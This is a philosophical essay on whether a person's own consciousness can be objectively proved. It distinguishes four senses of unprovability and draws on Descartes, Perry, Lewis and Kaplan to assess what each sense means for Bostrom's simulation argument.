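# Whether one's own consciousness can be objectively proved, and what that means for simulation arguments

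## What it means for a truth to be objectively unprovable

Consciousness here means subjective experience. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, to distinguish it from being awake or being able to think about oneself. Tasting coffee and having a headache are examples. A person with a headache can hardly doubt that she is having some experience, yet it seems that nothing she could show anyone else would prove it.

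The simulation hypothesis, the claim that we live in a computer simulation, looks just as hard to settle, because any observation made inside a good enough simulation would match the one made in an unsimulated world. The two problems are also connected, since the usual arguments for taking the hypothesis seriously assume that people who exist only as computations could be conscious. How much of a problem that is depends on what "unprovable" means, and it can mean at least four things here.

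### Public evidence and first-person evidence

Suppose Ruth tells a colleague that she has a headache. The colleague can hear her words and see her hand pressed to her temple, and a doctor could add a brain scan. All of this is public evidence, meaning evidence that any suitably placed observer could examine. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evidence, wanted every statement of empirical science to be tested against such evidence, which "does not depend essentially on the observer".

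Ruth also has first-person evidence, which is the evidence a person has simply by having an experience. Other people cannot have hers because they cannot literally share her headache. Chalmers (1999), in *First-Person Methods in the Science of Consciousness*, drew much the same distinction between third-person data, about brains and behaviour, and first-person data, about experience. He held that the job of a science of consciousness is to relate the two.

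Some philosophers have doubted that a private ache counts as evidence. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, began by treating private sensations as the foundation of all empirical knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later switched to public objects and events, largely because he came to think that private states could not support a science that different people share. The positivists combined this view of evidence with behaviourism in psychology, which oddly implies that Ruth would have no evidence of her headache until she noticed herself complaining about it. It seems better to accept that she has evidence but cannot share it with anyone.

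An objective proof is a demonstration from public evidence and logic that should convince any competent judge. The standard way to see why Ruth might lack one is to imagine a philosophical zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that behaves and speaks identically but has no experience. Zombie Ruth presses her temple, says her head hurts, produces the same scan and takes the same aspirin, but she feels no pain. Few if any philosophers think that zombies exist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* entry. They argue about whether the idea is coherent and whether such a creature is possible in some broad sense.

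### Four senses of "objectively unprovable"

Someone who calls it objectively unprovable that Ruth is having an experience could mean any of the following:

- (a) Descriptive: no complete description of the world in third-person terms contains this truth.
- (b) Deductive: the truth does not follow logically from the physical facts.
- (c) Public: no public test can establish it.
- (d) Internal: no process inside Ruth can certify it.

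In the descriptive sense, an objective account uses only terms that presuppose nobody's point of view. Such an account of every particle in Ruth's head may leave out what her headache is like. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, argued that every subjective phenomenon is tied to a single point of view, and that an objective physical theory seems bound to abandon that point of view. If so, nobody can objectively prove what her headache is like, because nobody can state it in objective terms.

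The deductive sense allows that vocabulary. We can add the sentence "Ruth is in pain" to the language and ask whether it follows from the rest of the record. Saul Kripke asked whether God, having created the whole physical universe, had to do any more work to provide for consciousness. Physicalists, who hold that the physical facts fix every fact, answer no. But "follow" is ambiguous here. Many physicalists think that pains are necessarily identical with physical states, although only investigation could reveal these identities. On their view, the physical facts guarantee Ruth's pain, but nobody could deduce it from them by reasoning alone. Deductive unprovability, as the term is used here, means only that such a deduction is impossible, which a physicalist can accept.

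Most tests are not deductions, so the public sense raises a separate question, which is whether a scan could settle that Ruth has a headache the way a blood test settles that someone has high blood sugar. *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters*, a paper on biological markers of pain, compares the two. A patient is hyperglycaemic if and only if her serum glucose exceeds some threshold, for example 125 mg/dl, however she feels. If doctors gave a "pain meter" the same authority, a high reading would mean that Ruth was in pain even if she felt none, and a low one would mean that she was not in pain however much her head hurt. The paper casts doubt on whether the idea of unfelt pain is even coherent, and points out that it could lead a doctor to prescribe a drug for pain the patient does not feel.

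Medicine has no such meter for headaches. *Decoding pain through facial expressions*, a study of patients with migraine, lists the lack of biomarkers and the inconsistency of patients' reports among the obstacles to assessing attacks. The review *Innovations in acute and chronic pain biomarkers* presents imaging and similar measures as a complement to self-reports. But instruments improve, so the present state of pain medicine is weak support for unprovability in the public sense. The serious claim is that no possible instrument could prove that someone is in pain. Researchers can calibrate a pain meter only on people they already have some reason to believe are in pain, mostly because those people have said so, and zombie Ruth would produce the same reading as Ruth. Scientific American's *How Do I Know I’m Not the Only Conscious Being* discusses the neuroscientist Christof Koch's wish for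 a "consciousness meter", which would measure consciousness as a thermometer measures temperature. That device would have the same problems.

The internal sense is the strangest of the four because it questions whether Ruth herself can be certain that she is conscious. Suppose that some process in her brain produces the judgement "I am having an experience". A faulty process could produce that judgement with no experience present, so the judgement needs checking. If another process in her brain does the checking, that process needs checking too, and so on without end. Catherine Reason (2016), in *Consciousness is not a physically provable property*, concluded from a regress of this kind that no physical system can be certain that it is conscious. By "provable" she means that the system can determine that something is certainly true, not that it can convince anyone else.

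A truth can be unprovable in one of these four senses and provable in another, so an argument for one kind of unprovability is not by itself an argument for any other. Suppose Ruth falls asleep on a train and dreams that she is at her desk. Perhaps nothing going on inside her can settle whether she is awake, but the passenger opposite can see that she is asleep. The truth would then be unprovable in the internal sense but easy to establish in the public one. Her headache has traditionally seemed to be the reverse case, because she can be sure of it and the passenger cannot. Deductive unprovability does not imply public unprovability either. If a law of nature tied a certain brain state to headaches, and doctors had good grounds for accepting that law, a scan could settle whether she had a headache even though pure logic could not. The hard part is how doctors would get those grounds.

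### Proof, evidence, certainty and knowledge

Ruth's colleague can have excellent evidence without having a proof. On the usual probabilistic account, something is evidence for a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before:

Prob(H given E) > Prob(H)

Suppose Ruth has a headache on 100 days out of 1,000 and mentions it on 80 of them. On 9 of the other 900 days, she claims a headache to get out of a meeting. Before she speaks, the probability that she has a headache is 10 percent. Once she complains, it is 80 out of 89, or about 90 percent, so her complaint is strong evidence. Conclusive verification would raise the probability to 1, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it at least somewhat controversial whether that ever happens for any hypothesis, so falling short of it is not unusual. However, the complaint does not change the odds between a conscious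 Ruth and a zombie Ruth, who would complain at exactly the same times without feeling anything.

In *Proof of an External World*, the philosopher G. E. Moore (1939) gave three conditions for a proof: the premise must differ from the conclusion, the person giving the proof must know the premise to be true, and the conclusion must follow from the premise. In his example, two people disagree about whether a page contains three misprints, and one of them proves that it does by pointing to each misprint in turn.

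Ruth can meet all three conditions, at least from her own point of view. "I have a throbbing pain behind my left eye" implies that she is having an experience, and the premise is more specific than the conclusion. If she knows the premise, her proof is as good as Moore's. But the doubter in Moore's example can look at the page and see the misprints for himself, while Ruth can't show her colleague the pain. Even if her reasoning is faultless, her proof isn't objective, because her colleague has no access to the premise.

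Moore also wrote, "I can know things, which I cannot prove." He thought he had conclusive evidence that he was awake and still could not prove it, partly because he could not list all his evidence. He admitted that his case against the opposite view relied on premises a sceptic would reject. But his basic point is hard to avoid, because a proof needs known premises, and if knowing each premise required a further proof, nobody could finish proving anything.

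Knowledge also differs from certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) distinguishes psychological certainty, which is being supremely convinced, from epistemic certainty, which a belief has when its standing is the highest possible. A person can be supremely convinced for terrible reasons. On the now common view that knowledge can be fallible, Ruth's colleague may know that she has a headache even though his grounds leave some chance of error. Ruth has a much better claim to epistemic certainty, and it does not require her headache to be a necessary truth. She might easily not have had one, just as Descartes could be certain that he existed although he might never have been born. A proof does not always bring certainty either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence* describe someone who recognises that her mathematical proof is correct,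 but then hears from experts that it contains a subtle flaw. She might no longer be justified in believing the result, even though the experts are wrong.

An unprovable claim can still be true, and someone can still know it. The number of people alive at this moment is either even or odd, so one of those answers is true even though nobody has evidence for either. Concluding that an unprovable claim is meaningless requires an extra premise, usually verificationism, the doctrine that a sentence has meaning only if someone could verify its truth or falsity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that assuming this doctrine in an argument about experience begs the question, because verificationists already have trouble explaining how people think and speak about what they feel. Ruth and her doctor, for example, seem to understand each other when she describes the throbbing.

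### Unprovability in Gödel's sense

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns provability within a particular formal system, so it is a poor model for a truth that nobody can prove. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a machine could check whether any given string of formulas is a proof. In its modern form, the theorem states that any consistent formal system able to carry out a modest amount of arithmetic has statements in its own language that can be neither proved nor refuted within it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* entry warns against reading this as a discovery of truths that cannot be proved in any absolute sense. A statement that is unprovable in one system is trivially provable in another that has it as an axiom. Anyone can write down a system with "Ruth has a headache" among its axioms and derive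 the sentence in one line, but this won't help her colleague find out whether she has one. The deductive sense comes nearest to Gödel's notion, since it also concerns what follows from a given stock of statements. But that stock is fixed as the physical facts, and adding the headache to it would change the question. The other three senses concern vocabulary, tests and self-checking, and none of them is relative to a choice of axioms.

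### What each sense would mean for simulation arguments

Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, the best known, concludes that either few civilisations ever run many simulations of people like us, or we are probably simulated ourselves. The four senses have quite different implications for this argument.

If Ruth's experience is unprovable only in the descriptive sense, this gives her no reason to think she is simulated. The programmers' complete log of a simulated Ruth would leave out what her headache is like, but so would a complete physical record of an unsimulated Ruth.

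Deductive unprovability would matter more. Someone who knew every line of the program and every state of the hardware could not deduce that the people in the simulation feel anything. Bostrom's argument would then need separate support for substrate independence, the assumption that consciousness can occur in materials other than living tissue. This would leave a gap in the argument but not refute it, because even a dualist, who thinks experience is something beyond the physical, can hold that laws of nature attach experience to the right computations as they do to brains.

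If instead no public test can establish consciousness, the programmers could not confirm that their simulated people were conscious, and we could not settle the question by building a simulation of our own. Bostrom's reasoning compares the number of simulated people who have experiences like ours with the number of unsimulated people who do. The first number would depend on a theory of consciousness that we could not publicly prove, though the theory could still be well supported.

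Some people reply to Bostrom that they are conscious, that no simulated person could be, and that they are therefore not simulated. Internal unprovability would do the most damage to this reply, because the reply treats its first premise as beyond question. If no process inside a person can certify that she is conscious, she may still know that she is, and she may also be right that no simulated person could be. But her argument cannot make its conclusion certain, because its first premise is not certain.

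## Why each person seems certain of being conscious

Most people would agree that "I am conscious" is beyond question. The best-known argument for this view comes from Descartes's *Meditations* (1641). Descartes looked for something he could not doubt, and found that he could doubt neither that he existed nor that things seemed to him a certain way. People mostly remember the argument about existence, but the claim about how things seemed is the one about consciousness.

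### What the deceiver can and cannot falsify

Descartes set aside any belief he could find a reason to doubt, without trying to prove it false. His senses had misled him before, so he would not trust them completely. It still seemed mad to doubt that he was sitting by the fire in a winter gown. But he had often dreamed exactly that while lying undressed in bed, and he knew of no conclusive sign that distinguishes waking from sleep.

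Dreams leave arithmetic alone, since two and three make five whether he is awake or not. To put arithmetic in doubt as well, he supposed that an all-powerful creator might have made him go wrong every time he added two and three. Denying that he has such a creator would not help, he thought, because the less powerful the cause that produced him, the more likely he is to be so defective that he always errs. For the rest of the exercise he imagined a powerful and cunning spirit bent on deceiving him. This deceiver can make him wrong about the sky, the earth, his memories and his own hands. The Second Meditation then goes roughly as follows:

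1. Descartes has persuaded himself that there is no world, and that there are no minds or bodies. Anyone who persuades himself of something exists.
2. Perhaps the deceiver planted the thought. Then the deceiver is deceiving somebody, and Descartes is that somebody.
3. So "I am, I exist" is true every time he says it or thinks it.
4. What is he, then? Eating and walking require a body, which the deceiver may have faked, so he strikes them out. He cannot strike out thinking, and he is certain of existing only for as long as he thinks.
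5. Thinking includes doubting, willing, imagining and seeming to perceive. He may not be seeing a light, because he may be asleep, but "certainly I seem to be seeing, hearing, getting hot".

Up to "I exist", Descartes's argument shows only that there is a believer. A false belief needs someone to hold it, but it may not need anyone to feel anything. Experience enters the argument when Descartes considers how things seem to him. The deceiver works by making things appear that are not there. To fool Descartes about the light, the deceiver has to make a light appear to him, and without that appearance there would be no deception.

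The weak point in Descartes's argument is the word "seem", which has two senses. "It seems to Ruth that the shop is shut" can mean just that she is inclined to believe it, and a deceiver could perhaps give that inclination to something with no experience. His argument requires the second sense, in which a headache seems to throb because it feels that way. Illusionists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not, explain the seeming as a kind of misjudgement.

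The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* explains that the argument works only in the first person and the present tense. Ruth cannot use it to be certain that Descartes is thinking. Nor can she use it to be certain that she existed last Tuesday, because she may only be dreaming that she remembers it. She cannot argue from "I am walking", because she may have no legs, but she can argue from "it seems to me that I am walking". The argument also doesn't tell her what she is made of, so a physicalist can accept every step. Descartes admitted at this stage that, for all he knew, he might be the body whose existence he was doubting.

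Augustine gave the sceptics much the same answer some twelve centuries before Descartes. In *The City of God* he wrote, "if I am deceived, I am." In *On the Trinity* he pointed out that a man who says "I know I am alive", rather than "I know I am awake", cannot be refuted by appeal to dreams or madness, because sleepers and madmen are alive too. But "I am alive", in the biological sense, is a claim about a body, and Descartes's deceiver could make it false, so Augustine's first version is safer.

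It is less clear that Descartes thought he had reached the highest grade of certainty. He distinguished mere awareness (*cognitio*) from perfect knowledge (*scientia*), and called "I exist" an item of *cognitio*. An atheist, he said, can be clearly aware that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but this is not perfect knowledge, because the atheist cannot rule out being deceived even about what seems most evident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues from such passages that, until Descartes had proved that God exists and is no deceiver, he meant his doubt to cover even his own existence. Many scholars read him differently. If this reading is right, the doubt applies to "I exist" only indirectly, by questioning the reliability of the mind that finds it obvious, as Reason's regress also does.

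### Inference or performance

"I think, therefore I am" looks like a piece of reasoning. Jaakko Hintikka, in *Cogito, ergo sum* (1962), asked whether it really is one. As a logical inference it would rely on this formula:

B(a) ⊃ (∃x)(x = a)

In words, if *a* has the property B, then something exists that is identical to *a*. Here *a* is "I" and B is thinking. Standard logic can prove the formula, but only because it assumes that every name stands for something that exists. Writing "I think" in this notation therefore already assumes "I exist". Without that assumption the proof fails. As Hintikka remarked, Hamlet thought many things, but it doesn't follow that he existed. The formula also holds for any property, so "I walk, therefore I am" would be an equally good argument, as Pierre Gassendi had objected to Descartes.

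Saying that Descartes must exist whether he is right or wrong in thinking that he exists is not enough to prove his existence. Hintikka compared this reasoning to an argument that cannot settle whether Homer existed: Homer was either a Greek or a barbarian, he must have existed to be either, and therefore he existed.

Hintikka's own reading explains the certainty of "I exist" by what happens when someone tries to deny it. Readers can understand a newspaper report that de Gaulle no longer exists, but if de Gaulle himself announces that de Gaulle does not exist, the announcement defeats itself. Hintikka called a sentence *p* existentially inconsistent for a person *a* to assert if "*p*, and *a* exists" is a contradiction. "I do not exist" is existentially inconsistent for everybody, and its opposite, "I exist", verifies itself whenever someone asserts it. On this reading, "I think" refers to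 the act of thinking that makes "I exist" verify itself, and is not a premise. Hintikka compared the relation of "I think" to "I am" with that of a light source to its light.

Inference and self-evidence may be compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that philosophers widely regard *modus ponens* (if P then Q; P; therefore Q) as self-evident, even though it contains an inference. Hintikka's reading has a more serious limitation for anyone interested in consciousness. He insisted that introspection is not essential to the performance, and that feeling or willing something would not serve. The performance has to be an attempt to make oneself believe that one does not exist. That attempt fails, and telling somebody else that one does not exist fails for the same reason.

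So the performance does not require an experience. If zombie Ruth announced that she did not exist, her statement would defeat itself just as Ruth's would. "I am not conscious" would defeat itself in the same way only if asserting anything required consciousness, which is part of what is in dispute. David Kaplan later traced the peculiarity of "I exist" to the meaning of the word "I", and his explanation does not involve experience either. If Ruth is certain that she is conscious, her certainty must come from something else, most plausibly the headache itself.

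### Whether there is only thinking

The physicist Georg Lichtenberg objected to the word "I" on the grounds that introspection reveals only sensations and thoughts. He wrote, "It thinks, we should say, just as we say, it lightnings." Bertrand Russell agreed that Descartes was entitled to conclude only that "there are thoughts". On this view, Ruth can say "there is a headache" but not "I have a headache".

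One answer, which goes back to Gottlob Frege, is that a thought must belong to somebody, so thinking requires a thinker. McGinn, in *The Cogito*, is sympathetic to this but points out a gap. Descartes concluded that *he* exists, not just that someone does, and the need for a thinker doesn't establish who the thinker is. Another answer is that the experience of pain includes a point of view, so part of what I feel is that the pain is mine. This is unlikely to convince people who report no such feature of their pains.

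Bernard Williams tried to show that the impersonal wording cannot work without a thinker. If it is thought that P, and it is thought that Q, it does not follow that it is thought that P and Q, since the two thoughts might be as separate as yours and mine. Suppose one thought is "nobody doubts Q" and a doubt about Q occurs elsewhere. Williams argued that the doubt can falsify the thought only if the two belong together, and that we need a thinker to put them together. Davies, in *The Impersonal Formulation of the Cogito*, replied that a doubt about Q makes "nobody doubts Q" false wherever the doubt occurs. A single person can also believe P and believe Q without ever combining them, so the failure to combine them does not indicate that a thinker is missing.

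Merlo elaborated the objection in *A defence of Lichtenberg*, replying to Christopher Peacocke's claim that anyone who understands "thinks" has conclusive reason, when thinking consciously, to judge "I am thinking". Merlo imagined a community of "poliselfists", who believe that every brain has several selves that think jointly, as several premises can jointly imply a conclusion that none of them implies alone. A poliselfist who notices some thinking will judge at most "we are thinking". She seems to understand both "I" and "thinks" fully, so moving from noticing the thinking to judging "I am thinking" apparently requires a theory about selves that introspection cannot supply. Merlo's defence is conditional because it sets aside the disputed claim that experience itself presents a self.

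Hennig, in *Lichtenberg's Point*, doubts that Lichtenberg meant any of this. He takes Lichtenberg's point to be that we often undergo our thoughts instead of producing them, which Descartes never denied. Even if the stronger objection succeeds, it barely weakens the certainty of being conscious. Ruth's headache hurts whether one self, several or none has it, so she can say "this pain is occurring" and leave open whose pain it is, if anyone's.

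### Where the certainty might come from

Philosophers have proposed several explanations of why Ruth cannot go wrong about her headache, and they differ in which mistakes they rule out. Two of them are mirror images:

- Infallibility: necessarily, if Ruth believes that she is in pain, she is in pain.
- Self-intimation: necessarily, if Ruth is in pain, she knows that she is in pain.

Infallibility means that Ruth never believes she is in pain when she isn't, though she could still fail to notice a pain while running for a train. Self-intimation means that she notices any pain she has, but she could still sometimes believe in a pain she doesn't have. She would need both principles to avoid both mistakes.

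The word "incorrigible" is ambiguous. It can mean that nobody else could ever show Ruth to be wrong, even if she is. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the Australian philosopher David Armstrong used it in 1963 to mean that a sincere introspective report cannot be mistaken, which is infallibility.

Ruth is not infallible about everything she believes about her own mind. She might conclude that she is jealous because her therapist told her so, and the therapist might be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* therefore considers a narrower claim, that she will not form a false belief if she carefully and attentively uses the way of knowing that is unique to self-knowledge. This is more plausible, but a defender could dismiss any mistake by saying that she was not careful enough. Infallibility also differs from certainty. Someone who believes a true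 theorem on a hunch cannot be wrong, because the theorem is necessarily true, but the hunch does not make them certain of it.

Acquaintance is meant to explain how a person could be infallible about her own experience, rather than just assert that she is. Russell held that a person is acquainted with whatever she is directly aware of, without inference and without having to know any truths about it. When she looks at a patch of red, she is acquainted with the colour. This awareness is not a judgement, so it can be neither true nor false. She can be mistaken when she judges that the shade is scarlet or that it matches yesterday's. An acquaintance theorist should therefore expect many errors in describing, comparing and remembering experiences. The theory need not guarantee certainty even about present experiences. In *Renewed Acquaintance*, Gertler observes that some recent defenders set very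 demanding standards for knowledge by acquaintance, and argues that the approach does not require them.

That leaves the problem of how awareness of a thing can support a belief about it, when awareness itself is neither true nor false. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, proposed that some beliefs contain the experience they are about. When Ruth attends to the throbbing and thinks "I am feeling *this*", the throbbing helps to determine what "this" means, a bit like the way a quoted word is part of the expression that names it. Without the throbbing she could not have that belief, so she cannot have it falsely. This protection from error covers very little, however. She can still be wrong in thinking "This is a migraine" or "this is worse than yesterday's", because both go beyond what she is feeling now.

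### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong thought that any belief about one's own mind could be wrong. In a simple version of his argument, Ruth's pain and her belief that she is in pain are distinct states, and any two distinct states could each exist without the other. So she could have the belief without the pain, which contradicts infallibility, and the pain without the belief, which contradicts self-intimation. Armstrong pictured introspection as the brain scanning itself, and any scanner can malfunction. He also pointed out that saying "I am in pain now" takes time, so by the end of the sentence its beginning is in the past and Ruth has to rely on memory.

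The premise about distinct states looks too strong. A father and his child are distinct people, yet nobody can be a father without having had a child. Armstrong's defenders can reply that this necessity comes from the word "father", since the man himself could have stayed childless. Critics who accept that reply have to show that the belief itself, not just a description of it, depends on the pain.

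Sydney Shoemaker denied that the belief and the state are distinct. As *Introspection and Distinctness* points out, Armstrong and Shoemaker both treated distinctness as the central question, and each inferred his theory of introspection from his answer. Chalmers's proposal gives one reason to side with Shoemaker about a small class of beliefs, because a whole is not distinct from its parts in the way Armstrong needs. Bogardus reasons in the opposite direction, taking our certainty of a fierce pain as a reason to doubt that introspection is a chain of causes like vision, in which only a law of nature connects each event to the next.

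Armstrong seems to be right about most beliefs but wrong about those that contain what they are about. A belief that contains an experience cannot be false, but it does not follow that Ruth can always tell whether she has such a belief. If the throbbing were removed from her belief, whatever made her say "I am feeling this" may remain. That would not be the same belief, but it might produce the same words and the same conviction. This is the central difficulty, because the zombie speaks with equal conviction.

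### How unreliable introspection is

Armstrong argued that introspective mistakes are possible. Eric Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argued that we make gross ones all the time, even about our present experience and even after patient reflection. For example, people who have been happy many times find that they cannot say whether joy is entirely a matter of bodily feelings, or whether all cases of joy have some feeling in common. Schwitzgebel also asks whether thinking has an experiential character beyond the images and feelings that go with it, and even philosophers disagree about this.

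*I lost my faith in introspection*, by jacktlab, describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's demonstration of the limits of peripheral vision, which anyone can try. A person sits in front of a mirror, stares into her own eyes, and draws a card from a shuffled deck without looking at it. She holds the card at arm's length, just out of sight to one side, and moves it slowly inwards while wiggling it. She sees the movement before she sees any colour, and has to bring the card surprisingly close to the centre before she can tell which one it is. Before trying this, most people would have said that they see a wide scene in colour and reasonable detail.

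Mental imagery is just as awkward. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it has its own chapter in Schwitzgebel's book *Perplexities of Consciousness*, alongside dreams, the perception of shape and human echolocation. Suppose that Ruth pictures the front of her house. Is the whole image sharp at once? Did the door have a colour before she asked herself about it? These questions are surprisingly hard to answer, even though the image is hers and she is having it now.

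Some of these cases support stronger conclusions than others. Ruth's failure to name the card shows that she couldn't identify it, but does not by itself show that she was wrong about how her visual field looked. *Introspective Insecurity* argues that Schwitzgebel's argument falls short of its aims in several ways, and asks why some kinds of experience are harder to introspect than others. A fierce headache, for example, seems much easier to recognise than the edge of the visual field. Still, it would be rash to explain away every case, and the old idea that the mind is transparent to itself seems seriously exaggerated.

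The natural reply is that these are all mistakes about what experience is like, and such mistakes don't show that there is no experience. If Ruth was wrong about how colourful her peripheral vision was, she still had peripheral vision. Commenters on a LessWrong copy of jacktlab's post argued similarly that the card trick casts doubt on people's beliefs about their experience, not on the experience itself. An illusionist among them answered that introspection is our only reason for believing that experience is private, ineffable and directly apprehended.

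The reply is correct but incomplete. Errors about what something is like are compatible with its existing or not existing. For example, people who disagree about whether ghosts are transparent are making mistakes about what ghosts are like, even though there are no ghosts. And some of Schwitzgebel's questions are already about existence. If thinking has no experience of its own beyond images and feelings, then people who report one are wrong about whether a whole kind of experience exists. Ruth could make that mistake about thought, and perhaps about some of her images.

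Ruth can retreat to the claim that she is having some experience. None of the cases counts against this claim, since each involves a person who is presumably experiencing something and misdescribes it. But nobody has a record of people who believed they were having an experience while having none, and it is hard to see how anyone could compile one, because such people would sound like everybody else. The absence of known failures is therefore weak evidence of reliability. Her claim has to rest on acquaintance, meaning that the headache is present to her and not merely reported to her. Schwitzgebel regards the infallibility that remains as trivial self-fulfilment. That description fits "I am thinking", which becomes true when someone thinks it, but it fits "this hurts" less well, because Ruth cannot make that true by thinking it.

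### The narrowest claim

The remaining claim is something like "some experience is occurring now", where "now" means the moment of the judgement. The claim does not refer to a lasting self, so Lichtenberg can accept it. It does not classify the experience as sharp or vague, as joy or anger, or as a migraine, so Schwitzgebel's cases do not count against it. The experience itself supports the claim, which leaves open whether experience is physical, what causes it, and whether it matches anything outside it.

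A dreamer can make the claim as truly as someone who is awake, and so can a brain in a vat that has never seen the world it seems to see. If simulated people can be conscious, a simulated Ruth with a headache can also make it truly, for the same reason.

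## First-person truths that a complete objective description leaves out

Ruth can be certain that some experience is occurring now. An objective description of the world could date every experience that ever occurs, but it could not contain the words "now", "I" or "here". So Ruth knows some truths that are unprovable in the descriptive sense, though the clearest examples of such truths have little to do with consciousness.

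### The shopper and the sugar

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry recalled following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each trip around the counter. Finally Perry realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, and he stopped to straighten the sack in his own cart.

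It is surprisingly hard to say what Perry came to believe at that moment. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, so that was not the new belief. Nor was it "John Perry is making a mess", because a man who had forgotten his own name could believe that and keep walking. Suppose he thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. Believing that this philosopher was making a mess would stop him only if he also believed "I am that philosopher", which brings back the word "I". The description might not even fit him, since he might have forgotten that he had shaved and that he was in an A & P, but "I am making a mess" would still be true.

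It is also not enough for the belief to be about the right man. Perry imagined seeing a shopper with a torn sack in mirrors at the ends of the aisle and correctly saying, "He is making a mess." The man in the mirror is Perry, but Perry doesn't realize this, so he would speed up to catch him.

Words like "I", "here" and "now" are called indexicals, and what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry called the "I" in his example essential because no other term for the same man explains why he stopped. "Now" works the same way. A professor believes all morning that the department meeting starts at noon, but he gets up only when he comes to believe it starts now.

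### The two gods

David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither god knows which of the two he is, and missing facts about the world cannot explain his ignorance, though they might explain Perry's in the supermarket.

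No further objective fact would let either god work out which mountain they are on. Let D be the complete objective description of their world, which both gods know. If D implied "I am on the tallest mountain", both gods could draw that conclusion, and the god on the coldest mountain would have reasoned validly from true premises to a false conclusion. That is impossible, so D does not imply it. The same argument applies if another objective fact is added to D, because the longer description is still true for both gods.

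Lewis took a proposition to be a set of possible worlds. The gods already know exactly which world is theirs, so he concluded that they are not missing knowledge of any proposition. The god on the tallest mountain would still learn something by ascribing to himself the property of living there, which the other god lacks.

A god who knows which world he is in still doesn't know which of its two mountains he is on. This answers the objection that the gods don't really know which world is theirs, because there may be a second possible world, exactly like the first except that the gods have traded places, and they can't tell which of the two they are in. Lewis was willing to grant the second world for the sake of argument.

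Neither god can identify himself by looking at what he is throwing. Lewis suggested that they may see every part of their world equally well, and so cannot tell where they are looking from, as people usually can. Lewis borrowed another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library without learning who or where he is. The books can help Lingens only if he can match them to what he sees around him, and "I am seeing this" is already a first-person belief. Similarly, if D included the fact that only the god on the coldest mountain had a headache, a god with a headache could work out which one he was. First-person evidence can supply what D leaves out, but only when the candidates have different experiences.

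### Certain, but not necessary

A god who doesn't know which god he is can still be sure that he exists. Kaplan (1979), in *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, explained how "I exist" can be certain even though the person who thinks it might never have existed. He distinguished two kinds of meaning:

- The character of a sentence is the rule that determines what it states in each context. A context includes an agent (the person speaking or thinking), a time, a place and a possible world.
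- The content of a sentence in a context is what it states there.

"I" refers to whoever says or thinks it. When Ruth says "I exist", the content is that Ruth exists, but when her colleague says it, the content is that he does.

A sentence is valid in Kaplan's logic if it is true in every context. Since every context has an agent who exists in it, "I exist" is valid, and it is true whenever anyone says or thinks it. A content is necessary if it is true in every possible circumstance, and "Ruth exists" fails this test, because her parents might never have met. In symbols, with □ for "necessarily":

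⊨ Exist(I), but not ⊨ □ Exist(I)

In most systems of modal logic, if a sentence is valid, then so is the claim that it is necessary. This principle fails in Kaplan's logic because some possible circumstances are not part of any context. For example, a universe with nobody in it is possible, but it has no one to think "I exist". "I am here now" is another valid sentence that states something contingent, since Ruth could have been in her garden instead. Kaplan noted that this sentence would not be valid if agents could lack a location, whereas "I exist" would stay valid even for disembodied minds.

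A truth can be certain from one person's standpoint without being a theorem when stated impersonally. Ruth can establish that she exists just by thinking "I exist", whereas a registrar would need documents to reach a conclusion with the same content. The registrar would learn nothing about Ruth from Kaplan's proof that "I exist" is valid, because when he says the sentence, it is about him.

"I am conscious" is not valid in this way, because Kaplan's agents need not feel anything. A rule that only conscious beings count as agents would make it valid, but would not help anyone who wondered whether she was conscious, because she would then have to wonder whether she was an agent.

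### The two parts of "I am conscious"

When Ruth says "I am conscious", what she says is true if two things hold:

- Ruth is conscious.
- I am Ruth.

This analysis covers what has to be true, not how Ruth finds it out. Lingens could know that he had a headache without knowing who he was.

Every objective description leaves out "I am Ruth", which is the kind of truth that the two gods were missing. This omission doesn't explain why consciousness seems to escape objective description, because the same omission occurs with weight. We can split "I weigh 60 kilograms" in the same way, into "Ruth weighs 60 kilograms" and "I am Ruth". An objective description leaves out the second part, yet nobody thinks that weight is beyond the reach of science. If consciousness is especially hard to capture, the difficulty must come from "Ruth is conscious".

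Two imaginary cases support this. A zombie duplicate of Perry would follow the sugar, stop at the same moment and straighten the same sack. If zombies are coherent, then whatever changed in Perry when he realised that he was the messy shopper, or at least the part of it that explains his behaviour, could also change in a creature with no experience. Frank Jackson's Mary is the reverse case. She is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she seems to learn what red looks like. She already knew who she was, so what she learns, if anything, does not seem to be her own location.

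Maung's *Reconceiving the Conceivability Argument for Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind* similarly distinguishes what an experience feels like from its belonging to a particular first-person subject. Philosophers discussing dualism usually concentrate on the feel and set the subject aside. Ruth's colleague would do the same. He wants to know whether Ruth is conscious, and "I am Ruth" doesn't help him, because it would be false if he said it.

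### Whether there are first-person facts

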